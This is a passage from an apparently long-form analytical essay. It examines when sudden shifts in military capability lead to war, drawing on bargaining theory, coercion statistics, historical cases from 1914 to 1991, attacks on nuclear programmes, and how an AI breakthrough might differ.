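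### Overwhelming strength

Leaders who overrate their own forces, or underrate the enemy's, will expect an easy victory and may demand more or attack sooner. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), Dominic Johnson attributes much of this to positive illusions, the tendency of mentally healthy people to overestimate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. A new technology probably makes the problem worse, because few people have seen it fail in combat and secrecy excludes many people who could point out its flaws.

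The historian Geoffrey Blainey made optimism central to *The Causes of War* (1973). He argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength, and end when the fighting has shown them which was right. In July 1914, for example, governments on both sides hoped for a short and victorious war.

Fearon's bargaining range shows how much optimism it takes to rule out a deal. If A and B put their own chances of winning at pA and pB, and war would do them harm equal to fractions a and b of the disputed stake's value, no deal can satisfy both when pA + pB is greater than 1 + a + b. If the harm to each side is 0.1, two governments that both rate their chances at 65% will fight, because 1.3 is greater than 1.2, but two that both rate their chances at 55% can still make a deal.

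A government that is 95% sure of victory can also make a deal if its rival agrees on the odds, so one side's confidence is not enough to cause war in this model. Blainey's argument works only if the rival disagrees about the odds, and Fearon's question of why the two sides cannot resolve that disagreement still needs an answer. A commitment problem can cause war even without mutual optimism.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a more specific form of superiority in *On Escalation* (1965). He pictured conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. A state has escalation dominance over part of the ladder if it has marked advantages on those rungs. Suppose a country would lose a naval clash, lose again if it responded with missile strikes, and do even worse if it used nuclear weapons. It gains nothing by escalating, so it should give way before the naval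 clash, and its rival can press it without much fear of a larger war.

This reasoning depends on the weaker side agreeing that it would lose at each level. It also requires that losing be worse than conceding, which may not be true if the demand threatens the weaker side's survival. Near the top of the ladder, an advantage may be worth little because both countries would be in ruins. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority still matters there, because a state that can destroy much of its rival's arsenal will accept more risk. Pauly and McDermott compare such a strike to a climber on Schelling's cliff who cuts the rope before pushing the other climber off. They point out that the knife may be too blunt, or that the other climber may see it and act.

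Strength can also make a state more cautious. *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (Kenkel and Schram 2024) compares two kinds of crisis. In one, a "contest of nerves", each side can apply pressure only by raising the risk of war. In the paper's example, a defender with less to fear from war takes the greater risk. The defender can take a safe step, with a 5% risk of war and 40% of the prize if war is avoided, or a risky step, with a 20% risk and 75% of the prize. If the prize is worth 1 and war is worth −2 to the defender, the safe step has the higher expected payoff, 0.28 against 0.20. If war is worth only −1, the risky step has the higher expected payoff, 0.40 against 0.33.

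In a "contest of capabilities", each step is a military action with its own cost. In an example from Kenkel and Schram, the safer action costs the more capable defender 0.10 and the weaker one 0.45, while the riskier action costs them 0.40 and 0.50 respectively. With these costs, the more capable defender prefers the safer action and the weaker one prefers the riskier, even though the more capable defender would still do better in a full war. Improving a state's capabilities at low levels of conflict therefore does not simply push it up Kahn's ladder. A state that can get most of what it wants through precise cyber operations may have less reason to gamble on open war.

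### Why strength often fails to win concessions

If strength worked as Kahn's ladder suggests, powerful states would usually get what they demand. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) assembled 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them (41.4%). Sechser does not count victories won by fighting as successes, so the threat that preceded the 1991 Gulf War is classed as a failure, although the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

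| State making the threat | Cases | Full compliance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outspent the target militarily | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

States making threats succeeded more often when they displayed force, but less often when they had more military power. Sechser warns that these simple comparisons between pairs of categories cannot replace an analysis that accounts for other differences among the cases. He also notes that Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often. A post on Duck of Minerva objects that, if the data are right, military weakness is an asset in making threats, which contradicts a very long tradition of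 thought about power.

Sechser's claim is more plausibly that powerful states make different threats. The objection would be strong if the claim were instead that a state could improve its bargaining position by disarming. *Goliath's Curse* explains powerful states' failures by the harm that giving in does to a target's reputation. A powerful state could compensate its target for this harm by asking for less or by offering something in return. Sechser's formal model suggests that a stronger challenger is more likely to underestimate the harm, so it offers too little and the target refuses. The percentages in the table fit this argument, but they do not show why any particular target resisted.

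Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, adds that power encourages riskier demands. In his basic model, one state makes a demand and the other must accept it or fight. As a hypothetical example, suppose the coercer would win a war with probability 0.6, and the target's losses from fighting could be anything from nothing to 0.4 of the prize, with every value equally likely. If the coercer's own losses from fighting would be 0.2 of the prize, its best demand is 0.7, which the target refuses a quarter of the time. If a new weapon reduces the coercer's losses to zero, its best demand rises to 0.8 and the target refuses half the time. The coercer's odds of victory are the same in both cases, but it loses less by fighting, as might a country that replaced pilots with autonomous aircraft.

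Sechser's main historical example is the Finnish crisis of 1939, in which Stalin hoped to get territory and bases without fighting. He softened some demands but passed up several Finnish counteroffers because he thought the Finns would not dare resist. His negotiators pointed at islands on a map and asked whether Finland might give up this one, hoping to find out where its resistance would end. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland eventually gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded, so in retrospect its refusal looks like it left the country worse off, but the Finns could not know how much he would have asked for if they had conceded peacefully. UVA Batten's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* draws a parallel with Ukraine in 2022, where Russia also invaded after its threats had failed.

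Threats can fail even when the target is sure the coercer will carry them out. Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Cebul and colleagues argue that the more powerful the coercer, the harder this is to believe, because a stronger state can more easily punish refusal but can also more easily come back with new demands.

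An experiment in March 2018 tested the argument on 1,028 Americans, who read about a fictional crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus, and threatened to put pressure on American forces if Washington refused. Some participants read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others read that the United States was. All participants also read either that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

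Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale and reduced belief in the assurance by about 0.18. A record of restraint increased belief in the assurance by 0.34 without weakening the threat, and it made participants about 13% less willing to resist. Superiority also reduced resistance, which seems to contradict Sechser's statistics. However, every participant saw the same demand, whereas real states can ask for more when they are stronger. Greater strength may help a state win a given demand while also tempting its leaders to make demands that fail. The typical participant was also unsure whether China would act, so extra power could make the threat more convincing. A state whose threats everyone already believes might gain little from extra power and still make its target afraid of what it will do next.

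Iraq's experience shows why a target may see no benefit in compliance. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that UN weapons inspectors gave Iraq no credit as it met more of their demands, and that Iraq had no guarantee against attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that Washington weakened its threats of 2002–03 by refusing to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he disarmed. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, sought and received such assurances before he dismantled his nuclear programme, but the United States helped to overthrow him in 2011, and other leaders are likely to remember both the assurances and the overthrow.

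Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports estimates that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count. He gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even after it complies. The coercer may have other demands backed by the same threat, another state may punish the target anyway, or a concession may reveal something that invites new threats. A government that admits it has a secret AI programme could fear all three. Pauly's remedies are to attach separate penalties to separate demands, to show control over allies who might interfere, and to tell the target what the coercer already knows. Assurances need not be perfect, because a target may accept some risk of betrayal to avoid a severe punishment.

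### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Whether a threat succeeds or fails does not show what the leaders believed. Better evidence comes from who moved first and when, what the leaders said in private, and how they responded when offered a way out.

| Evidence | Suggests foreclosed options | Suggests overwhelming strength |
|---|---|---|
| First move | The side whose position is getting worse acts first, even if it is weaker | The side that thinks it is ahead acts first |
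| Timing | It acts just before a deadline, such as the date a rival's system enters service, even if its own forces are unready | It acts when its forces are ready, whatever the rival's timetable |
| Private statements | Leaders consider alternatives, reject them and may admit that their odds are poor | Leaders expect a quick, cheap victory and spend little time on alternatives |
| Offered way out | Leaders accept if they trust the guarantee | Leaders refuse or increase their demands |

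Which state moves first is probably the weakest of these tests, because a state at the height of its power may also be the one that fears decline. Timing has a similar problem, because a state with a lead that will not last also faces a deadline. It may attack when it is confident of winning because it expects to have no good reason for that confidence a year later.

Private statements made before the decision are the best evidence of what leaders believed. Historians often wait decades for them, so governments judging a current crisis must rely more on the other evidence. They can learn something by varying their offers. If a leader rejects generous terms but becomes interested once a third party guarantees them, fear of later demands was probably the obstacle. A leader who is swayed only by a larger share of the prize, and not by better guarantees, probably expects to win it by force. A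 refusal alone proves little, because both kinds of leader might refuse an offer they don't trust.

### When both beliefs are present

A state that is strong today and expects to be weak tomorrow has both motives, as the declining state did in the earlier numerical example. If its leaders say that they can win and that they have no alternative, they may be telling the truth. Changing either belief might prevent the attack. An assurance about the future might be enough even if the leaders remain confident of winning, and so might evidence that victory today is less certain than they think.

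The two sides can also hold different beliefs. In 1939 Stalin was confident of an easy victory, while the Finns feared that concessions would lead to further demands. Cebul and colleagues, following the political scientist Thomas Christensen, describe a similar combination in Korea in 1950. The American advance across the 38th parallel into North Korea displayed American strength but also made American assurances harder to believe. Mao concluded that war with the United States was inevitable whatever Washington promised. In such a crisis, a further show of strength may confirm the weaker side's fears.

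Leaders who see no acceptable alternative to war may come to believe they can win it, because they have a strong motive to persuade themselves. Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is often cited as an example. Leaders who expect an easy victory may also come to believe that they had no alternative, because they had little reason to look for one.

### "No choice" as a justification made up afterwards

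Leaders have reasons to claim that they had no choice but to go to war. The claim makes an attack sound like self-defence and spreads the blame if the war goes badly. A sceptic can therefore object that foreclosed options explain how leaders justify wars in speeches and memoirs better than they explain why wars start.

Some governments deliberately make it look as though they have no choice. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that Austrian leaders hoped Serbia would reject, because a rejection would help them justify war in public. *Coercion, Survival, and War* similarly argues that one reason Washington has made demands that weak states could hardly accept is that doing so reduced the diplomatic and political damage of going to war.

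The objection justifies distrust of public statements, but it does not refute the explanation. Before they attack, leaders who believe their options are closing should behave differently from leaders who only want a pretext. They should look for alternatives even when the search is damaging or embarrassing, respond to credible guarantees, and sometimes go to war with odds they privately consider bad. A leader who only wants a pretext will avoid a serious search because it might succeed.

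Even private records can mislead, because an adviser who wants war may tell colleagues that diplomacy is hopeless in order to persuade them. Claims of confidence can mislead too, since governments exaggerate their strength to frighten rivals and reassure their own people. A historian should therefore apply the same standard to a leader who claimed certain victory as to one who claimed to have no alternative.

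Pauly points out that people who say they have no choice but to obey a law usually mean that the penalty for breaking it is too high. A credible punishment that is conditional on disobedience therefore gives them a choice. Similarly, leaders who say they have no choice but war usually have alternatives, such as losing territory, influence or office, but consider them unacceptable. They may sincerely believe this and still be wrong, either because the loss would be smaller than they fear or because war would leave them worse off.

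## Historical cases and statistics on past capability shocks

Archives that open long after a crisis let historians compare what leaders believed with what was true. In six well-documented cases, a great power faced a rival's sudden gain or a sudden threat to its own strength. Only two of the six ended in a war between great powers, and historians still disagree about why.

### Germany and Russian rearmament, 1914

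Russia spent heavily on its army after losing to Japan in 1905. In the summer of 1914 it adopted the Great Programme, which was to add almost half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border sooner. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could assemble its forces, so the new railways threatened the plan.

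Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". According to a later account by the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke urged a preventive war in the spring of 1914 because Russia would be too strong in two or three years. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne that June, German leaders thought they would lose their only dependable ally if they restrained Austria-Hungary. They promised to support it against Serbia and declared war on Russia on 1 August, after Russia mobilised.

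They were partly right about Russia. Its army was growing, and its troops entered East Prussia in August 1914 sooner than German planners had expected. But Germany destroyed one of the two invading armies within weeks, and the Russian state collapsed in 1917, the year the Great Programme was due to be completed. The war caused much of that collapse, so the collapse does not prove that Russia would have been weak if it had stayed at peace.

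Historians have argued about German motives for a century, and *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (Mulligan, 2016) notes that political concerns shaped the debate from the start. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility, and that an unstable regime chose war because it thought its position would worsen with time. According to a review on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, Marc Trachtenberg reread Fischer's documents and concluded that Fischer had overdrawn many of his interpretations. He rejects the claim that domestic pressure drove German expansion but accepts that the war was preventive. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility across several governments. *July Crisis 1914*, on 1914-1918-online, argues that war was not inevitable, but that some statesmen worked for a local war knowing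 that it might spread.

The diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to the German chancellor, records the chancellor's dread of Russian growth, but this evidence is in doubt because several historians think Riezler rewrote the entries for July 1914 after the war.

The same leaders had faced a similar choice in the winter of 1912. In *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), the historian John Röhl says that Germany had already decided to back Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia over Serbia when a British threat to intervene deterred it. Without German support, Austria-Hungary did not attack. Röhl finds it a "great mystery" that the same leaders believed eighteen months later that Britain would stand aside. If he is right, fear of Russia was not enough for German leaders to start a war, and they also needed some hope that it would stay manageable.

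### Japan and the oil embargo, 1941

Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the Roosevelt administration froze Japanese assets, and the freeze soon became a complete oil embargo that Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined. The shock came from a loss of Japan's own capability rather than from a rival's new weapon, but it came while the United States was also carrying out a huge naval programme begun in 1940.

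Osami Nagano, the Japanese navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that oil stocks would last two years in peace and eighteen months in war. Naval planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October 1941, feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing.

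Japanese leaders thought they could submit to American terms, wait until the oil ran out, or fight. In November they offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil. The United States called on Japan to also withdraw from China, where it had been at war since 1937. The Japanese cabinet took this as an ultimatum. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began a campaign to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

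Japan's oil shortage and naval decline were real, but it lacked other choices only if giving up its conquests in China was unthinkable. Its plan for victory assumed that the Americans would settle after early defeats. This proved badly wrong, and Japanese officials had good reason to doubt it beforehand. In August 1941, young officials and officers at the government's Total War Research Institute simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo reportedly replied that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904 either.

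The political scientist Dale Copeland treats Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a rational response to economic decline. Jack Snyder puts more weight on domestic politics. In his account, the army and navy each protected its own expansion plans, and neither would admit that Japan lacked the means to carry out both. Historians also dispute whether Roosevelt wanted a total embargo. Jonathan Utley argued that Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing and that officials below him turned the freeze on Japanese assets into a complete cutoff. If Utley is right, the United States put more pressure on Japan than Roosevelt intended, and Japanese leaders could not have known this.

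### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union, and in Britain the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war to impose international control of the bomb. Support for attacking the Soviet Union grew after the monopoly ended. In a July 1950 Gallup poll, just after the Korean War began, 14% of Americans favoured declaring war on the Soviet Union at once. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

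Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war, although Eisenhower raised the question several times with his advisers before ruling it out in 1954. They believed they could rely on alliances, economic aid and a larger arsenal instead. Many officials also thought that a surprise attack would betray American principles. Trachtenberg argues that preventive thinking nevertheless reached high levels of government, while the strategist Bernard Brodie remembered the supporters of preventive war as a very small but earnest minority.

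The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month.

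Stalin responded to the American bomb with a crash programme to build his own, helped by spies, and with a show of indifference. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin even though only the United States had the bomb. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) concludes that the American bomb probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise, because Stalin feared looking weak.

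The case is some evidence that states do not always exploit an overwhelming advantage, but it is weaker than it seems because, for most of the period, American planners did not think they could win quickly or easily.

### Sputnik and the supposed missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet ICBMs by the early 1960s.

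Eisenhower doubted that the alarm was justified, partly because secret U-2 flights had found little sign of large deployments, but he could not publish that evidence without revealing the flights. His government both raced and hardened its forces. It sped up its missile programmes, kept some bombers on alert, created the space agency NASA and paid for more science education. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and expanded the missile programmes further as president.

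The missile gap was in America's favour. A new estimate in September 1961, based largely on satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, and the true number was lower. Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead by boasting about missile production while he pressed the Western powers to leave Berlin. They stayed, and the American build-up left the Soviet Union further behind.

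Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles may also have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Some historians think he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 mainly to make up for the American lead, while others think he mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. If the first group is right, a capability the Soviet Union never had helped cause the crisis by provoking an arms race that the Soviets then lost.

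### Soviet fears of a first strike, 1981–1983

In the early 1980s the United States was expanding its forces and preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet officials believed the missiles could reach Moscow within minutes, although the Americans said their range was too short. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, warned that Washington was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. He launched Operation RYaN, in which officers abroad watched for signs such as extra lights at defence ministries or blood drives. Some officers thought the fear was absurd but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

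The KGB used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a US oversight board, the model gave the United States a fixed score of 100, and KGB analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior at 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was about 45.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American air force intelligence officer, Leonard Perroots, advised against raising his own side's alert level, and the exercise ended without incident.

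Historians disagree about how close the 1983 Able Archer exercise came to causing a war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", and Nate Jones, who edited a collection of declassified documents on the exercise, also takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, using Warsaw Pact archives, argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that November and that RYaN, their programme for detecting preparations for a nuclear strike, was still far from complete. American intelligence had reached a similar judgement in 1984. The sceptics have the stronger evidence about the leaders' immediate expectations, but this does not show that the broader fear was invented, since Andropov spent scarce intelligence resources on RYaN for years.

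Soviet leaders were right that their warning time was shrinking, but they misjudged American intentions. No evidence has emerged that Washington planned a surprise attack. Even the leaders who most feared one had no plausible way to win a nuclear war, so they kept watching for signs of an attack and prepared to retaliate.

### China's military reforms after the 1991 Gulf War

In early 1991 a US-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks and then defeated its army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. Iraq's army was large and had much Soviet and Chinese equipment, and Chinese officers could see that their own forces might do no better. No American attack on China was imminent, so China's leaders believed they had time to learn.

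In 1993 China adopted new strategic guidelines for preparing its armed forces to fight local wars under high-technology conditions. It bought Russian fighters and submarines, began cutting half a million troops in 1997, and built up missiles that could threaten American bases and ships. China was partly imitating American methods and partly looking for cheaper ways to defeat them. These reforms continued for decades.

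Taylor Fravel argues in *Active Defense* (2019) that the Gulf War changed Chinese strategy because it showed a new way of fighting at a time when the party leadership was united enough to let officers respond. Others give more weight to later clashes with the United States. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during Chinese missile exercises, and in 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which it called an accident. Both explanations could be right if the Gulf War set the direction of reform and the later clashes increased spending on it.

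The Chinese were right that precision weapons had changed war, but Iraq's defeat made the effect look larger than it was. Fewer than one in ten of the coalition's air-dropped munitions were guided. Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that advanced weapons produced such one-sided losses only because Iraqi troops were badly trained and had prepared their positions poorly. If he was right, a military that copied the technology but neglected training could not expect the same results.

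### What separated the attackers from the others

Germany and Japan both expected to decline by roughly a certain date and had an idea of how they might win. Andropov's Soviet Union feared for its safety but had no such idea. The United States in the 1940s had the strongest weapon in the world, but its leaders did not think they were running out of other options. China in 1991 was weak but faced no deadline.

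This pattern suggests that having few options left and having overwhelming strength are more dangerous together than apart, although Japan's leaders were far from confident that they had overwhelming strength. They hoped for a settlement after early victories, and several admitted that they could not win a long war. A slim hope of success may be enough for leaders to choose war when the alternatives look bad. Six famous cases cannot show how often this happens, so researchers have turned to larger samples.

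### Do states use windows of opportunity?

A window of opportunity is a period in which a state can fight on better terms than it expects to have later. Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) compared historical cases and argued that states rarely go to war simply because such a window is open. He was writing when American strategists feared that the Soviet Union would exploit a temporary advantage in missiles. Lebow thought leaders usually challenge a rival because of a pressing political or strategic need, and may do so even when the military balance is unfavorable to them. Germany fits this argument well, since it did not attack in 1905, when defeat and revolution had exhausted Russia, but went to war in 1914, when Russia was stronger.

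Lebow's method does not estimate how much a window raises the risk of war. In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera disagreed with Lebow, using case studies to argue that opening and closing windows are a major cause of war. Some of their disagreement is about what counts as evidence, since a leader who attacks because of a pressing need may still choose the date because of a window.

Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tested the preventive motive statistically in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). Preventive war depends on changes in power that leaders expect, but earlier studies had mostly measured changes that had already happened. Bell and Johnson therefore built a model to forecast each state's future chance of winning a war against another state. When a state's forecast chance of winning rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. This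 supports the bargaining models' main prediction, but the forecasts are only a substitute for leaders' beliefs. During the missile gap, for example, a forecast based on actual Soviet missiles would not have reflected American fears of a Soviet lead.

Schub also finds that the risk of war is not especially high when a rising state is approaching and passing its rival, which counts against power transition theory. He finds that large initial inequality between two states raises the risk. By that finding, preventive war would have been likely during the American nuclear monopoly, but none occurred.

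Most wars do not have preventive motives. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies about 29% of 79 major interstate wars, or roughly 23, as pre-emptive, preventive or both. That share depends heavily on definitions. Some scholars call a war preventive if fear of decline was one of several motives, while others require it to be the main one.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel to an AI project that a rival might want to destroy before it succeeds. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. On several other occasions, governments seriously considered an attack but held back.

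| Government considering force | Target | Result | What bore on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1960s | China | Held back | High military costs |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa | Held back | Washington did not agree to help |
| Israel, 1981 | Iraq | Bombed the Osiraq reactor | Fear of destruction by an Iraqi bomb |
| India, 1980s | Pakistan | Held back | Fear of international condemnation |
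| United States, 1994 | North Korea | Held back | High military costs, then a diplomatic deal |
| United States, 2007 | Syria | Held back | Fear of a political backlash |
| Israel, 2007 | Syria | Bombed the al Kibar reactor | One main facility to destroy |

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed attacks and serious plans for attacks on nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they had fought the other country before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies diverged. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. The direction of the effect is therefore clear, but its size is very uncertain. According to an entry of the same title in FORRT's atlas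 of replications, other researchers reproduced the figure from the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the pattern would hold in new cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters such attacks. This seems to conflict with the table, where the likely consequences stopped several governments. One explanation is that the dataset includes plans as well as attacks, so it still counts a government that considered a strike but rejected it because of the likely consequences. Fear of the programme may determine whether a government considers an attack, while the expected consequences help determine whether its leader approves it.

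According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Sobek, Foster and Robison found that nuclear programmes raise the risk of armed conflict before they are complete. The bargaining models would predict this.

Attacks also vary in what they achieve. Allied bombing of a Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943 set back production by a few months. In 1991 American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed some that the United States did not know about. Israel had an easier task when it attacked Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, because each country's programme depended on one main facility.

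### What happens inside a crisis

Once a crisis has begun, threats may frighten a rival into backing down or provoke it into fighting back. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of both effects in written accounts of 475 crises since 1918. Expert coders and a language model recorded 15,487 events, noting who did what to whom. The researchers counted each sentence that described an event as one step, which gave 7,126 steps, with a median of 13 per crisis.

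A statistical model then used 140 kinds of behaviour and detail, and how recently each had occurred, to predict how many steps remained. The researchers tested it only on crises they had kept out of its training. They treated an action as escalatory if it raised the predicted number.

Mobilisations, weapons tests, ultimatums and breaking off talks tended to mean that a crisis would last longer. New military alliances were the strongest such sign, although most people consider alliances cooperative. Surrenders, retreats and large gains of territory tended to mean that a crisis would end soon, as did mediation and, more weakly, battles. Douglass and colleagues conclude that neither a simple deterrence model nor a simple spiral of hostility fits the record. They prefer a bargaining explanation, in which fighting shows who is likely to win, while political realignments make the outcome harder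 to predict.

A capability shock would probably lengthen a crisis, since it makes the balance of power harder to judge. For example, a weapons test shows that a device works, but not who would win a conflict in which it was used.

However, the study measures how long a crisis lasts, which indicates little about how violent it becomes. A quick conquest counts as de-escalation because it shortens the crisis, although it would be a grave escalation by the usual definition. Each step is also one sentence of an account rather than a fixed period, so an hour of the Cuban missile crisis may take as many steps as a month of another dispute. Mediation may come near the end of an account because it works, because the crisis was already easing, or because authors tend to describe diplomacy last. The paper is also inconsistent about third parties that join a war. In its results they lengthen crises,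 but its discussion lists them among the events that end crises quickly.

Douglass and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. They rank actions by how much each contributes to the model's predictions, so a government cannot use the ranking to estimate how much longer a crisis would last if it issued an ultimatum.

### Shocks that never became crises

Studies that look only at crises miss the capability shocks that did not cause one. If 200 shocks led to 20 crises, and 5 of those crises led to war, a historian who studied only the crises would find that 25% ended in war, although only 2.5% of the shocks did. Most new weapons probably did not cause a crisis. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship that made its predecessors obsolete, no rival attacked the shipyard, and other navies built similar ships.

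Bell and Johnson avoid part of this problem because their comparison includes pairs of states that stayed at peace. Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce it by including attacks that governments considered and rejected. The data on the 475 crises do not reduce it, because they cover only crises that had already begun.

A different omission could hide how dangerous shocks are. If the threat of attack deters states from pursuing visible programmes, as Debs and Monteiro argue, the record will lack the largest and most threatening shifts and contain only those that rivals could tolerate or did not notice in time. Quiet concessions are also easy to miss, since a government that drops a claim because its rival has become stronger has good reason to give another explanation.

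*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, which develops Debs and Monteiro's argument, implies that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that are not arming at all. If a state could disable a rival's laboratories reliably and with little loss to itself, mistaken attacks could therefore become more common, because the state would risk less by acting on weak evidence.

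### Where AI differs from the historical cases

In the cases of weapons and armies, governments controlled the new capability, but private companies build many of the most advanced AI systems and sell access to customers in several countries. A government may learn about an advance at the same time as its rivals, and it cannot promise restraint on behalf of companies it does not control. Outsiders may also struggle to tell a commercial product from a military one. Israel bombed Osiraq even though it was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards, so civilian status might not protect a company's computing centre.

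AI is also easier to copy than earlier military technologies. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with good spies, and China needed decades to absorb the lessons of the 1991 Gulf War. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, which a thief could copy in hours. A rival can also train its own system on another model's answers. If copying is quick, a lead may end before it alters the military balance, so the trailing state has less reason to attack. An attack would also be less useful, because destroying one building does not destroy copies elsewhere. The copier still needs enough computing power to run the system and an organisation that can use it.

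AI capabilities are also hard to measure. Photographs largely settled the argument over the missile gap because launchers were large and fixed in place. Satellites can find data centres, and analysts can estimate how many chips they hold, but this doesn't show what a model can do or how well an army uses it. A false belief about a rival's AI could therefore last longer than the four years between Sputnik and the estimate of September 1961.

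Restrictions on advanced chips have more in common with the oil embargo of 1941, because both target a physical input that the other side cannot quickly replace. But Japan burned its oil and could calculate when its ships would stop, whereas the chips a country already owns keep working. A chip embargo slows a rival's growth without setting a date when its existing forces fail, so it should create less pressure to fight by a deadline. That pressure would increase if the rival's leaders came to believe that a decisive AI system was only a year or two away and that they could not build one without the missing chips.

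## War games and experiments with human players

Researchers can put many people through the same invented crisis, change one fact and compare what they do. Historians cannot rerun a real crisis, such as July 1914, with a different military balance. The experimental approach suits events that are rare or have never happened, such as a military upset caused by AI, for which there are no data. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, which argues for experimental war games about nuclear weapons, quotes the British defence official Sir Michael Quinlan on how events might run after nuclear use: "We have no empirical data beyond 1945".

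### What each method can show

In a war game, people play decision-makers in an unfolding conflict. Some games are about weapons. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would perform in small ground battles. A game like that cannot show whether a government would start the battle. Other games are about political decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution told The Record that she usually puts four to six people in a group and has them take roles such as head of state. Players argue, overrule each other and explain their plans, so researchers learn their reasons as well as their choices.

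Most organisers run a war game only a few times, often changing it between runs. If players attack, nobody can tell whether the scenario, the players or luck was responsible. In an experimental war game, researchers randomly assign many teams to different versions of the same scenario. If teams with a new weapon attack more often than teams without it, the weapon is the likely reason.

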